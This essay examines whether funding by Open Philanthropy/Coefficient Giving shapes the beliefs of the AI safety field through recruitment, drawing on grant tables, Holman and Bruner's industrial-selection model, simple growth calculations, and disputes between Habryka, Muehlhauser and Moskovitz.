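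An outsider should add 16.7 percentage points to his own estimate if he knows that the researcher started as a sceptic, and nothing if he knows that she was always an enthusiast. If he knows only her present opinion, he should add a ninth of 16.7 points, or 1.9, because she is eight times as likely to be an enthusiast who learned nothing as a sceptic who found good evidence.

With self-selection, an outsider should give her present opinion even less weight. If enthusiasts in the example are instead nine times as likely as sceptics to become researchers, the odds that she is an enthusiast who learned nothing rise to 72 to 1. The outsider should then add only 0.2 points, even though her opinion and her evidence are the same as before.

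Believers sometimes dismiss sceptics for not having read the arguments. Trammell thinks this is too hasty. A sceptic who knows that well-read people are worried, but isn't worried herself, has already judged how far to trust them. Her judgement may be bad, but she can't correct it just by deferring to people whose reliability she doubts.

A few researchers who changed their minds may be more informative to an outsider than a large survey of those who didn't. Hinton and Bengio became more worried as they learned more, while Garfinkel and Sevilla became less worried. A fair count would need to include both groups, as well as people who have left the field.

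## When the funder pays for recruitment

Coefficient Giving pays for much of the recruitment route into AI safety, including courses, fellowships and forums. This is a serious problem for the self-selection argument, because what looks like self-selection could be indirect selection by the funder. A newcomer may choose the field freely and sincerely, but the funder has helped decide which programmes she can choose from and how many places they offer.

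### Grants along the recruitment route

The table lists grants that Coefficient recommended under its old name, Open Philanthropy. Most of the figures come from grant pages published by Open Philanthropy, such as *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, or by Good Ventures, such as *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* and *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2025)*. Two come from Longterm Wiki's online compilation of grants, in *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* and *Effective Ventures Foundation — General Support*.

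| Recipient | Part in recruitment | Amount | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Runs LessWrong | $4.5m | September 2022 | Longterm Wiki |
| Effective Ventures Foundation | Federation formerly called the Centre for Effective Altruism | $11.4m | December 2022 | Longterm Wiki |
| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | Workshop on AI research and governance | $38,220 | Undated | Open Philanthropy |
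| BlueDot Impact | Introductory courses | $5.0m over two years | August 2024 | Good Ventures |
| BlueDot Impact | Introductory courses | $25.6m over three years | After August 2024 | Good Ventures |
| 80,000 Hours | Career advice | $1.1m | May 2017 | Open Philanthropy (2017) |
| 80,000 Hours | Career advice | $6.6m | October 2024 | Open Philanthropy |
| 80,000 Hours | Marketing and advertising | $2.7m | February 2025 | Good Ventures |
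| MATS, through another charity | Research fellowship | $2.6m | After June 2023 | Open Philanthropy |
| MATS | Research fellowship | $3.4m | June 2024 | Open Philanthropy |
| ERA | Research fellowship | $2.3m | 2025 | Open Philanthropy |
| London Initiative for Safe AI | Research centre | $1.6m | 2025 | Open Philanthropy |
| Constellation | Research centre | $16.8m | Undated | Open Philanthropy |

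These grants total about $84 million, but the list is incomplete. It leaves out, for example, a grant of about $1.5 million for MATS's third cohort. Transformer reports that donors close to effective altruism also fund the ARENA course but gives no amount. However, Open Philanthropy may have paid less than it announced. According to Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)*, Open Philanthropy changed the first BlueDot grant to about $2.5 million in February 2025.

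BlueDot's later grant is worth about $8.5 million a year, around seven times the yearly value of that reduced grant. Funding for student groups is harder to trace, because the Effective Ventures grant supported a whole federation and only part of the money can have reached them. The grant amounts also don't show what share of each programme's budget came from other donors.

Open Philanthropy stated its purpose openly when it placed the Effective Ventures grant in a focus area devoted to "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction." A funder would support these programmes if it wanted to enlarge a community of worried people, or if it thought the danger was real and the field was short of staff. Both are probably true of Open Philanthropy.

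### How industrial selection works

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) studies "industrial selection", in which companies choose which researchers to fund, and gives an example from medicine in which people died.

In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown of Harvard had proposed that suppressing irregular heartbeats might prevent heart attacks, but he warned that the drugs could make matters worse, and his group judged them by whether patients survived. Two enthusiasts, Morganroth and Winkle, judged the drugs by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks to measure, while survival took years. Drug companies funded the enthusiasts, who used the money to publish a great deal. Morganroth and others like him went on to write textbooks and sit on government advisory panels. Their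 quick test became standard, even among researchers whom no company paid.

A large randomised trial reported in 1989 that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate they had caused tens of thousands of deaths, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Morganroth recommended the same methods both before and after he worked with the companies. Winkle did change his mind. When he found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts.

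Conflicts of interest might still have influenced the cardiologists without their noticing. To rule this out, Holman and Bruner built a computer model in which funding cannot affect what a researcher believes.

1. Twenty researchers compare two options. Option A, no treatment, succeeds 50% of the time. Option B, the drug, succeeds 45% of the time.
2. Each researcher can run between 50 and 100 trials a round, and uses them on whichever option she thinks better. She then updates her beliefs by Bayes' theorem, using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with.
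3. Researchers measure success in different ways, so the rates they observe vary around the true ones. Some have methods that make the drug look better than no treatment.
4. In each round there is a 2% chance that one researcher leaves. Her replacement arrives with random beliefs but learns her methods from an existing member of the field.
5. A company pays for extra trials by any researcher whose methods make the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin, for instance three percentage points.

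The fourth step matters most for recruitment. The chance that a newcomer learns from researcher k is

P(k) = E(k) / ΣE

where E(k) is the number of trials k runs and ΣE is the total for everyone who could train the newcomer. Suppose all 20 researchers would normally run 75 trials, and five of them use methods that flatter the drug. One of the other 15 leaves. Without the company, the newcomer has a 5 in 19 chance, or 26%, of learning a drug-friendly method. If the company pays for 100 extra trials by each of the five, the chance rises to 875/1,925, or 45%. The next newcomer is then more likely still to meet a teacher of that kind.

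In the simulations, even modest funding made the researchers noticeably less likely to settle on the better option, and larger sums had a greater effect. Researchers who used different methods made some errors even without a company involved, because a field could drift towards a misleading method by chance. But when everyone used the same method, the company had nobody to favour, so its money had no effect.

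The funder doesn't need bad science either. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) points out that the favoured researchers may use perfectly reliable methods but study questions whose answers suit the funder. It adds that a propagandist then has more favourable results to publicise. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) applies the idea to technology companies, which can support "otherwise earnest researchers" without interfering in their work.

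### Does the model fit AI safety?

The parallel with AI safety is close in recruitment. Coefficient pays for fellowships in which established researchers train newcomers, and a mentor whose programme has more places will pass on her approach to more people. The surveys of AI safety leaders show that the field also has varied methods and priorities for a funder to choose among.

Unlike a drug company, Coefficient has no drug to sell, and its donors would presumably be relieved to learn that AI is harmless. More importantly, Holman and Bruner assume that the company backs the worse option. If a funder backs the better one, the same process should help a field reach the truth sooner. We therefore can't conclude from the model that Coefficient has misled AI safety, only that researchers' honesty would not have prevented it from doing so.

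Cardiology could also discover its mistake by counting deaths. Researchers with industry funding helped lead the trial that exposed the drugs' harm, so a biased field could still correct itself. Nobody can run a trial to find out whether advanced AI will kill everyone. Researchers can test whether present models deceive their overseers, but the results bear on extinction only through further arguments, and people disagree about those arguments.

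More funders would not necessarily solve the problem. In one version of the model, a public agency gives money to every researcher who runs more than 75 trials a round. Suppose two researchers can each run 60 trials on their own, and the company pays for 20 more by the one whose methods it likes. She reaches 80 and gets the public money too, while her colleague gets nothing from either funder. This policy made the field less reliable. The agency did much better when it ignored the trials the company had paid for. A new funder of AI safety might make the same mistake if it chose applicants by their fellowships and publications, because Coefficient helped pay for those.

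### What faster growth does to a field

A simpler calculation shows how much effect selective funding could have. Suppose a field has two camps of 50 researchers each. One thinks AI could well be catastrophic, and the other thinks the danger is overblown. A funder supports courses and jobs that suit the first camp, which grows by 20% a year, while the second grows by 5%. Nobody changes camp.

| Year | Funded camp | Other camp | Funded camp's share |
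|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 60 | 53 | 53% |
| 3 | 86 | 58 | 60% |
| 5 | 124 | 64 | 66% |
| 10 | 310 | 81 | 79% |

The share after t years is 1 / (1 + (1.05/1.20)^t), or about 79% after ten years. By then the doubters have 31 more colleagues than they started with and may feel that their work is going well, but their share of the field has fallen from half to about a fifth.

This is a large change, but it doesn't produce near-unanimity. If the two camps put p(doom) at 20% and 2%, the average rises only from 11% to 16%. But a funder can turn a majority that formed by self-selection into something close to a consensus. If the worried camp started with 80 of the 100 researchers, the same growth rates would give it 94% of the field after ten years.

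The two growth rates are assumptions. Coefficient's grants show that the funded programmes grew, but a fair test would also need the growth rate of the other camp, including sceptics who found work at universities or AI companies and aren't counted as safety researchers.

### Habryka's allegations

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, has made the most sweeping claims about what Open Philanthropy would not fund. In a forum discussion after Good Ventures cut some of its programmes in 2024, he said he could think of almost no organisation he had been excited about that could still get its money. His examples of organisations that could not included MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Lightcone itself. He also listed many of the people who had shaped the field, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hanson, and believed that none of them could get funding for the work they thought most important.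 He later allowed for one probable exception.

According to Habryka, the funder wanted grantees who would not embarrass it, say strange things in public or become its political opponents. He thought that nobody would tell applicants this, and that those who did not pick up on it would receive less money each time.

Habryka's claims are allegations, and he warned that he was speculating about motives and was more likely than usual to be wrong. His organisation had lost funding, which gave him a grievance but also first-hand knowledge of at least one case. He conceded that in 2022 Open Philanthropy had directly or indirectly funded almost everyone on his list. If he is right, the policy was new, so it can't explain who entered the field in the decade before.

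The people on the list also complicate the charge, because Yudkowsky is among the most alarmed people in the field and Hanson is one of its best-known critics. A funder that turned both away would not be selecting for a high p(doom), but it might be selecting for politeness or for opinions a respectable foundation can defend. That could make the field more moderate in tone without changing its average estimate.

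Habryka had heard that Open Philanthropy would not fund anything even slightly right of centre. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its work on AI governance and policy, called this far from the truth, but he partly confirmed it by acknowledging that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy. He said his team regularly recommended such projects to other donors and that suitable projects were scarcer than money. Habryka doubted this and thought the funder's choices had kept it from meeting many of the people who could do the work. They could both be right, since few people will plan a project if they expect its natural funder to refuse.

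### The Good Ventures exit

In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of smaller causes, which made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and would not take on new ones in the near term. Alexander Berger, writing for Open Philanthropy, apologised to the affected grantees. He said his staff had hoped to explore, for example, whether digital minds could deserve moral concern, but Good Ventures would not fund that work. He also called relying so heavily on one donor a structural risk.

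A participant in the discussion listed the other areas they knew the funder had left: wild animals, invertebrates such as shrimp, and gene editing. Habryka disputed the official description, alleging that the donors had refused to fund people and organisations associated with certain ideas, even for other work. The funder has published nothing that confirms this.

Dustin Moskovitz took part in the discussion. (His account no longer shows his name, but other participants addressed him by it.) He said every cause takes his attention and energy as well as his money, and he preferred to use them where he had conviction. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time without being convinced and would rather someone who felt strongly about it took over.

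A donor who was tired of defending projects he didn't believe in stopped paying for them, and anyone who needed his money to study digital minds had to find another sponsor or another subject. None of this required researchers to be afraid. In October 2025 Berger's organisation reported that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds and, case by case, more right-of-centre AI policy work. A graduate who chose her research topic while that funding was unavailable might have chosen differently a year later.

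There was also some evidence of fear. Habryka told Moskovitz how people at Open Philanthropy felt about his decisions, and Moskovitz accepted that there was "empirically a chilling effect". He said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. He was relying on Habryka's description, and the people concerned were grantmakers more than researchers. But if a donor's own advisers hesitate to disagree with him, it's reasonable to suspect that some grantees do too.

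### Grantmakers from the same community

A funder can also select for an outlook unintentionally if its grantmakers share it and recognise it more easily in others. The former head of an AI policy advocacy group checked the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of the AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and found nobody who had made grants outside effective altruism. One had spent a decade as a mainstream charity's chief development officer, a job that mostly involves raising money. Three had worked for a few years at other mainstream non-profits, and two had done so briefly in unrelated roles.

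The critic describes a typical career as a couple of years of safety research, then building the movement or running a small organisation, then grantmaking. Many grantmakers therefore followed much the same route as the applicants they now judge.

The critic complained mainly that these funders have no written scoring system. In the critic's previous work on homelessness grants, applicants could see in advance how many points each result would earn, and grantmakers had to justify their preferences against that list. Without such a system, a grantmaker may favour a proposal because it sounds like her own thinking and sincerely believe she is judging its quality. The critic sent the five funders an advance copy. Several people offered corrections, but none changed this point.

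The count doesn't directly measure beliefs, and two people with the same career can disagree about almost everything. LinkedIn profiles can also omit jobs. The critic wanted donors to move money from research to advocacy and had run a group that would have benefited. Still, the method is easy to repeat, and the funders had a chance to name anyone the critic had missed.

However, similar careers don't show who influenced whom. If a foundation hires its grantmakers from the community it funds, the community also influences the foundation.

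### Muehlhauser's reply

Muehlhauser published a general answer to claims of this kind in late 2024. He said that Open Philanthropy turned down the vast majority of the opportunities it came across, often because another donor would be a better fit, and that most of the guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong. He welcomed new funders even if they didn't share his priorities or want to work with him, and said his colleagues had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors over the previous year.

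He claimed that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental premises, including whether AI poses a global catastrophic risk at all. He added that its grantees often contradicted one another and sometimes campaigned for nearly opposite policies. If he is right, Open Philanthropy doesn't strictly require grantees to share its beliefs.

How much this weakens the case for funder selection depends on figures that Muehlhauser didn't give. Three hundred dissenters would suggest openness if there were 600 grantees, but not if there were 6,000. The size of the grants matters too, because a sceptic with $50,000 for one paper can't train anyone, whereas BlueDot's $25.6 million could introduce thousands of people to the case for AI risk. Muehlhauser said that most of the funding in this area went to developing talent and producing basic knowledge, because the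 risks were so uncertain. That is a sensible response to uncertainty, but spending on talent also has the most effect on who is in the field ten years later.

Habryka replied that the other donors provided too little money to make much difference. He estimated that Good Ventures provided about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied this, especially for his own team, and Habryka offered to bet that the share was above 90%, while admitting he knew much less about AI policy. He also guessed that Good Ventures was less tolerant of criticism than Open Philanthropy was. Neither settled the point with published accounts.

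### Who influenced whom

The field's defenders can point out that Yudkowsky's warnings came long before the funding. 80,000 Hours was also already giving free career advice when it received its $1.1 million grant in 2017, which it planned to use to hire staff, raise salaries and expand its marketing.

The best evidence that the community influenced the funder is the history of Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy. In May 2012, when he was running the charity evaluator GiveWell, he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI) on LessWrong and did not recommend giving it money. One of his objections was that it had neglected the possibility of building AI as a tool that gives people information, as a map application does, instead of as an agent that acts on its own. In 2016 he wrote publicly that he had changed his mind about the importance of risks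 from AI and the promise of the effective altruism community.

After his critique, Karnofsky moved towards the field's position. If researchers took their opinions from people with money to give, the field should have moved towards his. Muehlhauser, who led MIRI before he joined Open Philanthropy, also brought his view to the funder. He has said that since 2010 his reading of the arguments has been that superintelligence, built under anything like present conditions, would probably kill or severely disempower everyone.

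A researcher's statement that she held her belief before she was funded answers the charge that money created it, but it is a weak answer to Holman and Bruner. Morganroth also held his views before any company paid him. Industrial selection requires a funder to find people who already agree with it, so we would expect honest researchers to say they believed it first. The drug companies, however, had commercial reasons to prefer one method, whereas Karnofsky seems to have taken up the cause because its supporters or the evidence persuaded him.

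Even a funder that learned its opinions from a community can change that community by paying for it to grow. Suppose the field had 100 people in 2015, 80 worried about AI and 20 not, and the growth rates are the same as in the earlier example. Without the funder, both groups grow by 5% a year, so after ten years the field has 163 people and 80% of them are worried. With the funder, the worried group grows by 20% a year while the other still grows by 5%, so after ten years the field has 528 people and 94% of them are worried.

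In this example, the funder accounts for about 365 of the 495 worried researchers but only 14 percentage points of the field's agreement. These two effects are easy to confuse. A critic can be right that most of these careers wouldn't exist without the funder even if a defender is right that most of the field would have agreed anyway.

### Fear of the funder and dependence on it

Funder selection is compatible with the fourth premise of the self-selection argument, that neither entry nor exit depends on fear of the funder. A student who answers an advertisement for career advice, takes a course and wins a fellowship may never have heard of Good Ventures, let alone worried about offending it. Moskovitz's remark about a chilling effect is a reason to think some people may fear the funder, but he was talking more about open disagreement with a donor than about decisions to enter or leave AI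 safety.

A stronger premise, that the funder has no effect on who enters or leaves the field, is almost certainly false. Coefficient's money affects how many people hear the case for AI risk, how many can afford to study it full-time and which of them find jobs. Each researcher now in the field would probably hold the same views if the money came from somewhere else, as defenders sometimes say, but a different funder might have paid for different people, who might have held different views.

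How different is an open question, and a remedy for industrial selection could help answer it. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) consider allocating research funding at random, so that nobody can consistently favour the methods that suit a sponsor. Coefficient is unlikely to allocate $1 billion this way, but it could draw lots among the proposals that fall just above or below its usual standard, where its grantmakers are least sure of their judgement. If it did this for training programmes and surveyed the safety researchers in each subject or region several years later, it could see whether its funding had changed their beliefs or only their number.
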